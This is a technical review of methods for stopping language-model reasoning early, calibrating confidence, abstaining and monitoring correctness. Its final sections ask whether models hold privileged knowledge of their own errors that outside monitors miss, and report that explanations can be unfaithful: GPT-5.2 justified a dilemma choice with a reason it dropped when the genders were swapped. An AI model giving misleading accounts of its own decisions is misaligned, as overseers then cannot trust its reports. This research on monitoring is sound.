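*Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) adjusts how long a model reasons during the run. After each chunk of reasoning, a controller scores the model's confidence in the answer it would give now. The score can come from, for example, the probabilities of the answer's tokens or a probe on the hidden states. If the score reaches an upper threshold, the model stops and answers. If it falls below a lower threshold, the controller gives up on the problem.

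The lower threshold rises during the run, so that the model has to become more confident on schedule:

λ₋ = *l* + (*u* − *l*) / (1 + exp(−*c*(ω − *sB*)))

Here ω is the number of tokens so far and *B* is the budget. The threshold rises from near *l* towards *u*, while *c* sets how steeply it rises and *s* sets when it rises. With a budget of 10,000 tokens, *l* = 0, *u* = 0.9, *c* = 0.001 and *s* = 0.5, the threshold is about 0.04 after 2,000 tokens, 0.45 after 5,000 and 0.86 after 8,000. If the model's score stays at 0.5, the controller ends the run at about 5,200 tokens. A constant lower threshold would not end this run, because the score never falls.

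Choosing these thresholds by hand is difficult, since a score of 0.9 may go with few errors on one signal and many on another. Users of *Conformal Thinking* instead state how much error they will accept, ε. A program tries many thresholds on a set of graded runs and measures the error each one causes. It then adds a safety margin, because a small sample can make a threshold look better than it is, and keeps the thresholds that still come in under ε. Among these it picks the one that wastes the fewest tokens. If the method's assumptions hold, then

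P(*R* ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

where *R* is the true error risk and δ is a small chance that the sample was misleading. For the upper threshold, *R* is the share of all questions on which the model stops with a confident wrong answer. For the lower one, it measures how often the model would have had the right answer at the steps that the controller cut off.

Wang, Suresh and colleagues tested the method with Qwen3-8B on 1,011 AIME problems from 1983 to 2025. They used 50 problems to choose the thresholds and repeated the test with 40 random splits. The error on the remaining problems consistently stayed below the target with the safety margin, but exceeded it in many runs without the margin. The lower threshold saved the most computation when many problems were too hard for the model. With only an upper threshold, the model kept thinking to the limit on those problems because its confidence never got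 high enough to stop.

This controller has to learn how the solver's confidence relates to its errors and how fast that confidence usually rises. The second proved more fragile. When the researchers chose thresholds on short runs and applied them to long ones, the lower threshold did not reliably control its risk, while the upper one was hardly affected. The guarantee also assumes that each risk only rises or only falls as its threshold increases, which is hard to verify on a small sample.

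### A stable answer may not be a finished one

A controller could also ask the model for its current answer at intervals and stop it once the last few answers agree. This seems to require less information about the solver, since the controller does not use its probabilities. Mo and colleagues tested 3,520 versions of this rule on recorded runs of two models across three mathematics benchmarks. The versions differed in how many recent answers they compared (from 1 to 30), what share had to match, how often they asked, and a few other settings. The researchers set three pass marks in advance. The strictest allowed a loss of one percentage point in accuracy and required a saving of at least 10% of the tokens. The other two allowed larger losses but required larger savings.

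No version met any of the three criteria on the problems reserved for selection. The best version that kept accuracy within one point saved 0.2% of the tokens. On the training problems, 478 versions had passed, so a study that used only those problems might have reported success.

In one recorded run, the model gave the same wrong answer, 37, ten times in a row. A controller that required three matching answers would have stopped it at token 256, but the full run reached the correct answer, 46. Mo and colleagues argue that an answer forced early is often a placeholder, not one the model has settled on. To test this, they asked for an answer at the same points of the same runs using two different wordings. If the model had already settled on a wrong answer, both wordings should have produced it. The two answers differed 54% of the time in the first tenth of a run and 16% near the end.

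Requiring more agreement reduced the problem but eliminated most of the savings. A rule that waited for 12 matching answers saved 32% of the tokens, but about one in nine of its stops came at an answer that later changed in the full run. Of those 216 stops, 155 prevented the model from correcting a mistake, and only 16 kept a right answer that the model would have replaced with a wrong one.

The same test gave a much better result for DEER, a 2025 method that stops when the model is confident in a trial answer at a natural break in its reasoning. DEER met all three pass marks, and under the strictest it saved 28.2% of the tokens while losing 0.33 points of accuracy. It differs from the agreement rules in both the signal it uses and when it checks that signal, so the researchers varied these one at a time. Checking confidence at the agreement rules' regular intervals allowed a safe saving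 of 13.9%, while checking agreement at DEER's natural breaks allowed only 3.9%. The agreement rules' weaker results therefore come mostly from the signal, at least when a controller uses agreement alone on competition mathematics. DEER's controller has one number to set for its solver, the confidence threshold. Even an agreement rule would have to account for how long this solver tends to repeat a placeholder.

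### Predicting whether more attempts will help

Agreement is better evidence when it comes from separate attempts at a problem, because the other attempts can outnumber one that went wrong. *AERA* (Wang, Tsang and Qian, 2026) uses a controller to set the number of attempts. A frozen 7-billion-parameter model makes four, and the controller either accepts their combined answer or runs more, raising the total in steps to 8, 16, 32, 64 and at most 128.

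More attempts do not always improve the result. Across 792 pairs of neighbouring checkpoints on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the combined answer changed from wrong to right 42 times and from right to wrong 14 times. In six of those 14 cases, the leading answer's share of the votes grew. The controller is therefore trained to predict a target that is 1 if the current answer is wrong but will be right at a later checkpoint, and 0 otherwise. This is a crude version of the value of computation, since it covers whether more attempts would help but not by how much.

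The controller uses a small neural network whose input is 55 numbers, all measured from outside the solver. They include vote shares and how those shares have changed, how often the solver restarted its work, how similar the responses are in meaning, and how much computation the solver has used. If the network predicts a high enough chance of recovery, the solver continues to the next checkpoint.

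On 300 new GSM8K problems, this controller reached 92.61% accuracy and used 96% fewer tokens than making 128 attempts at every problem, which reached 93.01%. Most of that token reduction required no prediction, because the controller stopped after four attempts on 283 of the problems, and a fixed rule of four attempts scored 92.47%, which is statistically indistinguishable from the controller's score. The evidence that the controller gives more attempts to the right questions comes mainly from GPQA, where it averaged 34 attempts per question and scored 38.4%. When the researchers randomly shuffled the same numbers of attempts among the questions, accuracy fell to 33.9%. However, they chose the threshold for that comparison after seeing the results, and a separate GPQA test with live generation did not meet its accuracy requirement. A simpler rule that uses only the vote counts scored 39.0%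 on GPQA with 82 attempts and did about as well as the trained controller on GSM8K.

This controller depends on the solver's past attempts more than the other controllers here do. It has to learn from the solver's recorded attempts on the same benchmark which response patterns usually come before a recovery. Wang, Tsang and Qian found that what it learned on one benchmark transferred unevenly to others, so they do not recommend using one controller for all benchmarks.

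### When the budget runs out mid-attempt

Every stopping rule also needs a limit for runs that nothing else stops, and that limit may fall in the middle of an attempt. *Budget Boundary Effects in Test-Time Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) examines what happens then, using 19,200 recorded attempts by the model gpt-oss-20b on 120 competition problems. Half the recordings carry the label "low" reasoning effort and half "high". In the simulation, the solver makes up to 16 attempts one after another, and the controller returns the most common answer. A strict controller stops at the token cap and discards the unfinished attempt. An advisory controller checks the cap only between attempts, so the current one can finish. For the high-effort recordings, the results were:

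| Token cap | Strict: accuracy | Advisory: accuracy | Advisory: average tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 18.5% | 61.6% | about 18,700 |
| 8,000 | 33.7% | 61.9% | about 21,300 |
| 16,000 | 47.2% | 62.4% | about 26,400 |
| 32,000 | 62.0% | 63.3% | about 38,100 |

At the 4,000-token cap, the whole difference comes from cases where the strict controller had no answer to return, which happened 80.5% of the time. About 86% of its tokens went into attempts that it discarded. The advisory controller used about 18,700 tokens, nearly five times the nominal cap, and scored 61.6%. A fairer comparison is with the strict controller at a 16,000-token cap, which used 16,000 tokens and scored 47.2%. Even this does not establish an advantage at equal computation, because the two controllers may use very different amounts on any one problem. A strict controller could also use budget forcing to get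 an answer from the unfinished attempt, although Mo and colleagues' results suggest that such an answer would often be a placeholder.

Both controllers read only the token count and whether an attempt has finished. But choosing a sensible cap requires knowing how long the solver's attempts usually are. With the same model on problems from the 2025 Harvard–MIT tournament, the median attempt took about 1,300 tokens in the low-effort recordings and hit the generation limit of 32,768 in the high-effort ones. A cap of 4,000 tokens therefore leaves room for three typical low-effort attempts, but only the beginning of a typical high-effort one.

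## Can confidence and refusal to answer be added after the fact?

A controller that stops a model at 90% confidence makes sense only if answers with that score are right about 90% of the time. For many solvers, the true figure is lower. Some language models are fairly well calibrated after pretraining, and trainers can teach a model to state its confidence more accurately. An engineer can also leave the solver frozen and add a wrapper, a small program that corrects its scores or withholds its answers. To fit the wrapper, the engineer usually runs the solver on problems it has never trained on and records the score for each answer and whether the answer was right. Using the solver's training problems would make it look more reliable than it is, because a network often gets almost all of them right.

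### Rescaling the scores

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) point out in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that training can keep raising a network's confidence even after it classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, because higher confidence still reduces the training penalty. They compared several methods for correcting this after training, using image and document classifiers.

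A classifier computes a raw score for each possible answer and converts the scores into probabilities. With two classes, the confidence depends only on the gap between the scores. A gap of 3 gives 1/(1 + *e*⁻³), or about 95%. Temperature scaling divides all the scores by one number, *T*. With *T* = 2, the gap shrinks to 1.5 and the confidence falls to 82%. The fitting program picks the *T* that gives the right answers in the held-out set the highest probability overall. The highest score stays the highest after division, so the solver's answers and accuracy do not change.

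Platt scaling, an older method for two classes, fits two numbers, *a* and *b*, and returns σ(*az* + *b*), where *z* is the raw score. Isotonic regression assumes only that the chance of being right never falls as the score rises. It sorts the held-out answers by score and fits a staircase that never goes down, where each step's height is the share of right answers in that step.

To measure the result, Guo and colleagues used expected calibration error (ECE). A program sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the difference between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages these differences, weighted by the number of answers:

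ECE = Σ (*n_b* / *n*) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Suppose 100 answers are split into two bins by confidence. The first bin has 60 answers with an average confidence of 0.9, and 48 of them are right. The second has 40 answers with an average confidence of 0.6, and 24 are right. The first bin is off by 0.1 and holds 0.6 of the answers, while the second is exact, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06.

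On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, temperature scaling cut the ECE of a 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3%. Isotonic regression cut it to 5.0%. Matrix scaling, a more flexible wrapper that fits about 10,000 numbers for this task, raised it to 25.5% because it overfitted the small held-out set. The old methods are still in use. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) applies temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression to a 70-billion-parameter language model.

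A low ECE can be misleading, though. If a solver is right on 70% of problems, a wrapper that always returns 0.7 has an ECE of zero but doesn't help decide which answers to withhold. For this reason, *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a study of language models that grade other models' work, treats ECE as secondary to the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). The constant wrapper has a Brier score of 0.21, while a perfect one would have 0. ECE also depends on where the bins begin and end.

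Task difficulty distorts ECE too. A model that always states 95% confidence looks well calibrated on a test where it scores 95% and badly calibrated on one where it scores 50%, although it assesses itself the same way on both. *Decoupling Metacognition from Cognition* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tries to separate a model's self-assessment from its task performance using signal detection theory, which psychologists use to compare people's confidence with their performance.

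AUROC, a common measure of ranking, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score that ranks perfectly has an AUROC of 1, and the constant wrapper has 0.5, the same as random scoring.

### When to withhold an answer

An abstention gate needs a threshold. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and abstaining costs 0.2. If the answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected cost of giving it is

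(1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × 0 = 1 − *p*

Answering has a lower expected penalty than abstaining when 1 − *p* is below 0.2, so the gate should answer when *p* is above 0.8. At exactly 0.8 the expected penalties are equal, so it can do either. This is Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow. In general, the threshold is 1 minus the penalty for abstaining.

Calibration matters here because the gate compares confidence with a fixed threshold of 0.8. A score gap of 2 gives 88% confidence before temperature scaling and 73% after it with *T* = 2. If the lower figure is correct, an uncalibrated gate would accept the answer at an expected loss of 0.27, when abstaining would have a loss of only 0.2. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. But as *Classification with Rejection Based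 on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, the gate only has to place each answer on the correct side of the threshold, so mistaking 0.88 for 0.96 doesn't change its decision.

Often nobody can put a cost on an error. Engineers then look at every threshold at once. Coverage is the share of problems that the gate lets the solver answer, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Plotting one against the other gives the risk-coverage curve. Suppose a solver gets seven of ten problems right, and the wrong answers rank fourth, eighth and tenth by confidence:

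| Answers given | Wrong answers | Selective risk | Risk with a perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 1 | 20% | 0% |
| 7 | 1 | 14% | 0% |
| 10 | 3 | 30% | 30% |

With a perfect ranking, every right answer comes before every wrong one, so errors begin only when coverage exceeds the solver's accuracy. The area between the actual and perfect curves measures how much error the imperfect ranking adds.

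Rescaling a single score can't reduce this area. If a wrapper replaces 0.95 with 0.82 and 0.88 with 0.73, the first answer still ranks above the second, and a gate that answers half the problems will still answer the same half. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, prove this for any rescaling that preserves order. Isotonic regression can even increase the area slightly, because it fits a step function and gives all the answers on one step the same score.

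Temperature scaling is a partial exception when there are more than two options, because it adjusts all the raw scores and not just the final confidence. Raw scores of 2, 0 and 0 give a confidence of 78.7%, and scores of 1.3, 0 and −10 give 78.6%. At a temperature of 2 these become 57.6% and 65.5%, and the order reverses. In Rabanser and Papernot's tests on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling improved calibration but left the gap to the perfect curve largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the gap the most.

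A wrapper that uses more than one number can also improve the ranking without retraining the solver. For example, *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) subtracts the average from each problem's raw scores, then divides them by their overall size, which differs from problem to problem. Other wrappers use the solver's hidden states or learn from the records of many solvers.

### Guarantees from past problems

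Conformal prediction takes a different approach. It returns a set of answers, together with a guarantee on how often the set contains the right one. Suppose the solver answers multiple-choice questions and the user wants the set to include the right answer at least 90% of the time. The procedure has three steps:

1. Run the solver on 99 graded questions. For each one, record 1 minus the probability it gave to the right answer, so that a high number means a bad miss.
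2. Sort these numbers and take the 90th smallest as the threshold. Say it is 0.85.
3. For a new question, keep every option whose own number is at most 0.85, which means every option with a probability of at least 0.15. If the solver gives the four options 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05, the set contains the first two.

The guarantee comes from counting. If the new question is of the same kind as the other 99, its number is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. In general, with *n* graded questions and an allowed miss rate α, the threshold is the ⌈(1 − α)(*n* + 1)⌉-th smallest number, and

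P(the set contains the right answer) ≥ 1 − α

This works even if the solver's probabilities are badly calibrated, although a poor solver will produce large sets. The argument requires the questions to be exchangeable, meaning that the 100 questions were equally likely to arrive in any order. This is true of random draws from one pool, but not if the questions get harder over time.

The 90% is also an average over all questions. If easy and hard questions are equally common, the sets could contain the right answer for 98% of the easy ones and only 82% of the hard ones and still meet the guarantee. The guarantee does not extend to a gate that answers only when the set has a single option, because the questions that pass the gate are no longer a random sample.

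### Agreement in meaning

A language model's free-form answers create a further problem, since one correct answer can take many forms. If a model is asked for the capital of France, "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with different probabilities, and a score based on wording will count the variation as doubt. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measure the variation in meaning instead. Their method samples ten answers to the same question. A second language model checks whether each answer implies another and the other way round, and answers that imply each other go into one cluster. The semantic entropy is then

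SE = −Σ *P*(*c*) ln *P*(*c*)

where *P*(*c*) is the probability of cluster *c*. In the simplest version this is just the share of the ten answers that fall in the cluster. If all ten agree, the entropy is 0. A split of five, three and two gives 1.03, and ten different meanings give 2.30. A gate can then withhold answers when the entropy is high.

Across 30 combinations of tasks and models, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790. The averages for the other methods were 0.691 for entropy over wordings, 0.687 for a probe on the model's hidden states, and 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer was true, with some graded examples in the prompt. Clustering answers by meaning can fail. When one answer gave the launch date of a television service as 1998 and others gave it as 1 October 1998, the method counted them as disagreeing.

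The spread of a solver's answers is information about the solver that an outsider can measure without access to its internals. Farquhar and colleagues remark that models seem better at knowing what they don't know than earlier work had suggested, but "they just don't know they know what they don't know". Semantic entropy, like any measure of agreement, misses mistakes that a model makes every time. In a statement from the University of Oxford (2024), Farquhar called confident, systematic errors the most dangerous failures.

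Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, combine agreement with a conformal threshold. In their experiments, the model Gemini Pro gives a main answer and ten further samples, and then judges how many of the ten match the main answer. If fewer than λ match, the system abstains. They choose the smallest λ for which

(*n* · *L*(λ) + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α

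where *L*(λ) is the share of the *n* graded questions that would get a wrong answer. With 99 graded questions and a limit of 5%, the gate may let through at most four wrong answers, because the formula adds one as a safety margin. If the questions are exchangeable, the expected error rate on new ones stays within the limit. This is an average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can still produce a threshold that is too lenient.

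The method kept errors within the limit on both test datasets. On the long-answer dataset, it abstained less often than a gate based on the model's log-probabilities, and on short trivia answers the two were about equal. But the guarantee depends on the program that labels answers as wrong. When the researchers checked 100 of the longer answers by hand, they found that a standard measure of word overlap had mislabeled 45 of them and a language model used as grader had mislabeled 4.

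The limit also applies to all questions, including those the system declines. If the system answers 20 questions out of 100 and gets five wrong, its error rate is 5% by this count, but 25% of the answers users receive are wrong. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore bounds the chance that an answer is right when the system gives one. For example, if a solver is right on 40 questions out of 100, and a gate passes 50 of its answers, including 36 of the right ones, then 72% of the answers given are right. The paper's gate also measures how strongly the layers that store factual knowledge change the model's hidden states. Across six datasets, an average of 75.0% of the answers it passed were right, more than with any method it was compared with. However, the proof uses the solver's accuracy on the calibration questions in place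 of its true accuracy, so with few calibration questions the bound is closer to an estimate than a guarantee.

A system can hedge a doubtful answer instead of refusing to give it. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) describes a wrapper that calibrates the confidence score and then rewrites the answer with a suitable hedge.

### Calibration without graded answers

Sampling ten answers to every question takes about ten times the computation, and grading answers takes human work. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, avoid most of this computation and grading. The solver answers each calibration question twice, and a program records whether the two answers agree. A single result is weak evidence, but many together are informative. If the solver's average token probability is near 0.9 on 50 questions,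 and the second answer agrees with the first on 35 of them, the wrapper learns to replace 0.9 with 0.7. Isotonic regression does this over the whole range of scores. After calibration, the solver needs to answer each new question only once.

The researchers tested nine reasoning models on mathematics and general questions, in 36 combinations. Recalibrating the token probabilities cut the average ECE from 0.197 to 0.069, close to the 0.051 of a wrapper fitted to graded answers. AUROC barely changed, from 0.655 to 0.647, as expected when rescaling a single score. To improve the ranking, they trained a small predictor of agreement on the model's hidden states, which raised AUROC to 0.708 with an ECE of 0.084. A version that read the question and answer through a separate model did almost as well, with an AUROC of 0.705. Sampling 100 answers to every question did much better than any of these,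 with an AUROC of 0.836.

Because the wrapper learns how often the solver agrees with itself, and only indirectly how often it is right, it misses consistent mistakes too.

### When the problems change

Zollo and colleagues also fitted their wrappers on one dataset and tested them on another, for instance fitting on GSM8K's grade-school problems and testing on a multilingual mathematics set. The average ECEs were:

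| Method | Mathematics, same dataset | Mathematics, new dataset | Questions, same dataset | Questions, new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw token probabilities | 0.102 | 0.101 | 0.293 | 0.290 |
| Recalibrated token probabilities | 0.045 | 0.140 | 0.094 | 0.180 |
| Learned score, recalibrated | 0.046 | 0.095 | 0.119 | 0.157 |
| Agreement among 100 fresh samples | 0.037 | 0.035 | 0.144 | 0.141 |

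On new mathematics problems, the recalibrated probabilities were worse than the raw ones. A given token probability corresponds to a different rate of agreement on each dataset, so a correction that fits one can be wrong for the other. The learned score held up better, but on mathematics it was little better than the raw probabilities. Fresh sampling did not degrade at all because it doesn't rely on a correction fitted to earlier data, but it needs 100 answers to each question.

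Image classifiers show the same pattern. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that wrappers improve calibration on mildly corrupted images but can worsen it on severely corrupted ones. Rabanser and Papernot found that ranking suffers too. The gap to the perfect risk-coverage curve grew as they corrupted images more heavily, so abstaining no longer separated easy cases from hard ones.

One remedy is to give more weight to the calibration problems that most resemble the new ones. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* requires that the calibration set include every kind of problem that will come up, and that the solver's chance of being right on a given problem stay the same. A simpler remedy is to refit the wrapper. Temperature scaling fits only one number, for which *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) uses about 300 questions. But someone first has to notice that the problems have changed, and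 a wrapper that only rescales the solver's score can't detect this, because it gives the same confidence to any problems with the same score. Rabanser and Papernot therefore recommend pairing an abstention gate with either a more robust way of ranking answers or a separate check for such changes.

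## Does a solver know things about its own errors that outsiders cannot learn?

Most confidence wrappers start from something the solver produces, such as a token probability or a set of sampled answers. An engineer could instead train a different model on the solver's record of right and wrong answers and use that model as the monitor. How much this loses depends on the solver's privileged knowledge, which is information about its correctness that is present in its own states and that an outside model can't recover. Any capable model with a good record to learn from can do the monitoring if there is no such knowledge, but if there is a lot, a monitor without access to the solver's states or weights will miss errors that it could have caught with access.

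To test for privileged knowledge, researchers train two predictors on the same questions, labeled by whether the solver answered correctly. They build one from the solver, either by reading its hidden states or by fine-tuning a copy of it, and the other from a different model in the same way. If the first does better on new questions, the solver's states or weights may contain information that the other model lacks. But one model may simply be a better predictor overall, a problem that *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises about such comparisons. A fair test therefore has each model predict both itself and the other.

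*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) reports an early test of this question with two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, which had the same architecture but different pretraining data. The researchers trained each model to estimate, from a trivia question alone, its chance of answering correctly. Each model was slightly more confident on the questions that only it got right. On the 650 questions that only A got right, A's average estimate was 0.46 and B's was 0.41. On the 826 that only B got right, B's average was 0.48 and A's was 0.41. The researchers also trained each model to predict whether the other would answer correctly. B predicted its own success better than A did (AUROC 0.872 against 0.846), but the two models predicted A's success equally well.

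### Predicting another model's mistakes

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, repeated the test with larger models. They fine-tuned Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict their own and each other's results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with subjects ranging from law to physics. When the predictor read only the question, the results were:

| Solver | Predictor | Accuracy | AUROC |
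|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | Llama3-70B | 77.6% | 0.747 |
| Llama3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 78.2% | 0.753 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-72B | 83.1% | 0.763 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama3-70B | 82.8% | 0.732 |

The accuracy figures are of little use because Llama gets 78.3% of MMLU questions right, and a predictor that always said "right" would do about as well as either model. AUROC is more useful. By that measure, Qwen beat Llama by 0.006 at predicting Llama's success and by 0.031 at predicting its own. On average, the two self-predictions scored about 0.01 higher than the two cross-predictions. Xiao and colleagues found no consistent self-advantage across five model families. One small difference without error bars doesn't overturn that finding, but a weak effect remains possible.

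When the predictor also read the solver's response, the outsider did much better. Qwen reached an AUROC of 0.875 on Llama's answers, while Llama reached 0.788 on its own. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, which helps it recognise wrong answers. They also had five smaller models judge one another's answers without training. Qwen3-8B was the best judge of all five, but it did worst on its own answers, with an AUROC of 0.794 against 0.819 to 0.844 on the others'. One possible reason is that when a model answers wrongly because it has learned something false, the same falsehood affects its grading.

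A predictor that doesn't have to be the solver can learn from many solvers at once. Xiao and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on the pooled MMLU records of eight solvers, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and called it a Generalized Correctness Model. For comparison, they trained eight separate copies, each on one solver's record, with the same total amount of data and training. The averages over the eight solvers were:

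| | Eight separate predictors | One shared predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80.7% | 82.9% |
| AUROC | 0.825 | 0.866 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.026 | 0.024 |

The shared predictor had higher accuracy and AUROC for every solver, and lower calibration error for five of the eight. Qwen3-8B was itself one of the solvers. When trained to predict its own success, it reached an AUROC of 0.835 with only its own record and 0.867 with all eight records, so adding data on the other seven solvers improved its predictions.

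Xiao and colleagues then used the shared predictor to decide when Llama3-70B should abstain. With errors limited to 5% of the answers given, Llama answered 30.0 percentage points more of the questions than with decisions based on its own confidence, and 10.8 points more than with decisions based on a separate predictor. The first comparison is uneven, because Llama's confidence came from an untrained yes-or-no judgement with an AUROC of only 0.584. The 10.8-point gain better measures what the other solvers' records add.

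The researchers varied what the outsider could read to find out what it relies on. Its accuracy in predicting Llama3.1-8B's success was 72.0% from the question alone, 78.9% with the chosen option added and 82.0% with the full response. The wording helps because "I believe the answer is 4" suggests more doubt than a bare "4". *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) similarly reports that, for models that generate their answers, ten features of the visible text predicted correctness at least as well as probes on the hidden states.

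The shared predictor generalized better to new solvers than to new kinds of questions. On Phi-3-mini, which was not among its eight solvers, it beat a predictor trained on that model's own record (AUROC 0.876 against 0.853). When Xiao and colleagues moved it from MMLU to TriviaQA, it ranked answers as well as a predictor trained on TriviaQA, but its calibration error was 0.105, compared with 0.023 for the other predictor. Recalibrating it on 5% of the new data reduced the error to 0.031.

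### Questions on which models disagree

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, argue that tests on ordinary question sets can hide privileged knowledge because models tend to fail on the same questions. In their data, any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems.

Suppose a solver and an outside model agree in this sense on 80 questions out of 100. One predictor has perfect information about the outside model's results and none about the solver's, so it predicts that the solver will succeed exactly where the outside model does. A second predictor reads the solver's own states but makes some mistakes. Their correct predictions might be:

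| Predictor | All 100 questions | 80 questions where the models agree | 20 questions where they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the outside model's results | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Reads the solver's states | 80 | 68 | 12 |

The two tie on the full set, although only the second has information specific to the solver. Their results differ only in the last column.

Ashuach and colleagues tested this with Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They trained probes on the hidden states at the last token of each question, before the model had written any of its answer. Each probe predicted whether a particular solver would be right, using either that solver's hidden states or another model's. They trained the probes on all kinds of questions, then scored them separately on the questions where one model was right and the other wrong.

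On the full test sets, the solver's own states gave no reliable advantage. Gemma's states predicted Gemma's factual answers slightly better than the other models' states did, but they were also usually the best outside source for predicting the other two models' answers, which suggests that Gemma represents questions better in general. On the disagreement questions, the solver's own states gave an advantage in all nine combinations of three models and three factual datasets. They gave no such advantage on either of the two mathematics datasets.

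The researchers put the factual gap at about 5%. This is the share of the possible improvement that the solver's own states achieved:

gap closed = (AUROC_self − AUROC_outside) / (1 − AUROC_outside)

The raw differences are smaller. In a follow-up that added the 32-billion-parameter Qwen-3-32B to the outside models, probing a solver's own states instead of an outside model's raised AUROC on factual questions by 0.015 to 0.034 for the three smaller solvers. For Gemma on TriviaQA, the published figures imply an AUROC of about 0.53 for the probe on its own states and 0.50 for the probe on the best outside model's, so even the better probe was barely better than chance. These figures are averages over all the layers probed, including early ones that showed no advantage. At the best layers, the gains ranged from 0.030 to 0.081. Qwen-3-32B had a significant advantage on two of the three factual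 datasets and none on the third.

Part of the gap may come from the test's selection of questions on which the two models have opposite results, rather than from extra information in the solver. If an outside model's states contain information about its own success, that information predicts the wrong result for the solver on every such question, which puts the outside probe at a disadvantage. But the same selection produced no gap in mathematics, so it can't create one by itself. The states of some of these models must therefore contain information about which facts that particular model can recall.

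Ashuach and colleagues attribute the contrast to different sources of difficulty. Whether a model can recall who won a certain prize depends on what its training data contained and what it retained, whereas the difficulty of a mathematics problem depends mostly on the problem's structure, which any competent model can assess. Consistent with this explanation, the advantage on factual questions appeared only from about the tenth to fifteenth layer onwards, where other research locates factual recall. The explanation also fits the small self-advantage that Kadavath and colleagues found on trivia with models trained on different data.

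The mathematics result is narrow. The probes read the solver's states before it started working, so they could not detect signs of trouble that appear partway through a solution. One of the two mathematics datasets also had only 142 to 216 disagreement questions for each pair of models. Identifying disagreement questions requires grading both models, so a monitor can't choose to look inside the solver only on those questions. On the ordinary mix of questions, a probe on another model's states did about as well as one on the solver's own.

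### Predicting behaviour

Privileged knowledge is hard to detect by asking models to predict correctness, because different models tend to get the same questions right. Models differ more in the details of what they write. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, fine-tuned models to predict properties of their own output in hypothetical situations, such as whether it would favour a short-term or a long-term option. They then trained a second model on the same record of the first model's behaviour. Llama 70B predicted itself with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted it with 31.8%. GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4% accuracy, while Llama predicted it with 36.6%. Because each model predicted itself better than the other did, general ability can't explain the gaps of 13 to 17 points. The advantage did not extend to long outputs or to sycophancy, the tendency to go along with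 a user's opinion.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, note that a model could produce this result by simulating itself. It would process the hypothetical prompt much as it would the real one, then read off the required property. This requires access to the model's own weights, but no separate representation of its states. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly attributes the self-advantage to a model's access to its own learned abstractions, not to any explicit awareness of how it processes information.

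Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, looked for the same kind of advantage in models' explanations of their decisions. A model might read a patient's profile, predict heart disease and explain why. A second model, the predictor, then guesses what the first would say about a similar patient whose profile differs in one or two features. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it, and the researchers compute how much of the possible improvement the explanation provides:

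gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if the explanation raises the predictor's accuracy from 80% to 86%, the gain is 30%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases in areas such as health, business and ethics, the gains ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%.

A plausible explanation from any source might help, so Mayne and colleagues replaced each one with an explanation by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The results for the top three models in each family were:

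| Family | Own explanation | Another family's explanation | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

All five differences are statistically significant. Some of the advantage may come from reasoning that the model wrote before answering and the outsider could not read. But the Gemma models, which do no such reasoning, also had an advantage. Still, the outsider's explanation provided 88% to 95% of the benefit of the model's own.

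A model's own explanation can also mislead. Between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong guess. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight and kill four men, giving the reason that swerving to kill four women would mean taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

### Results that point the other way

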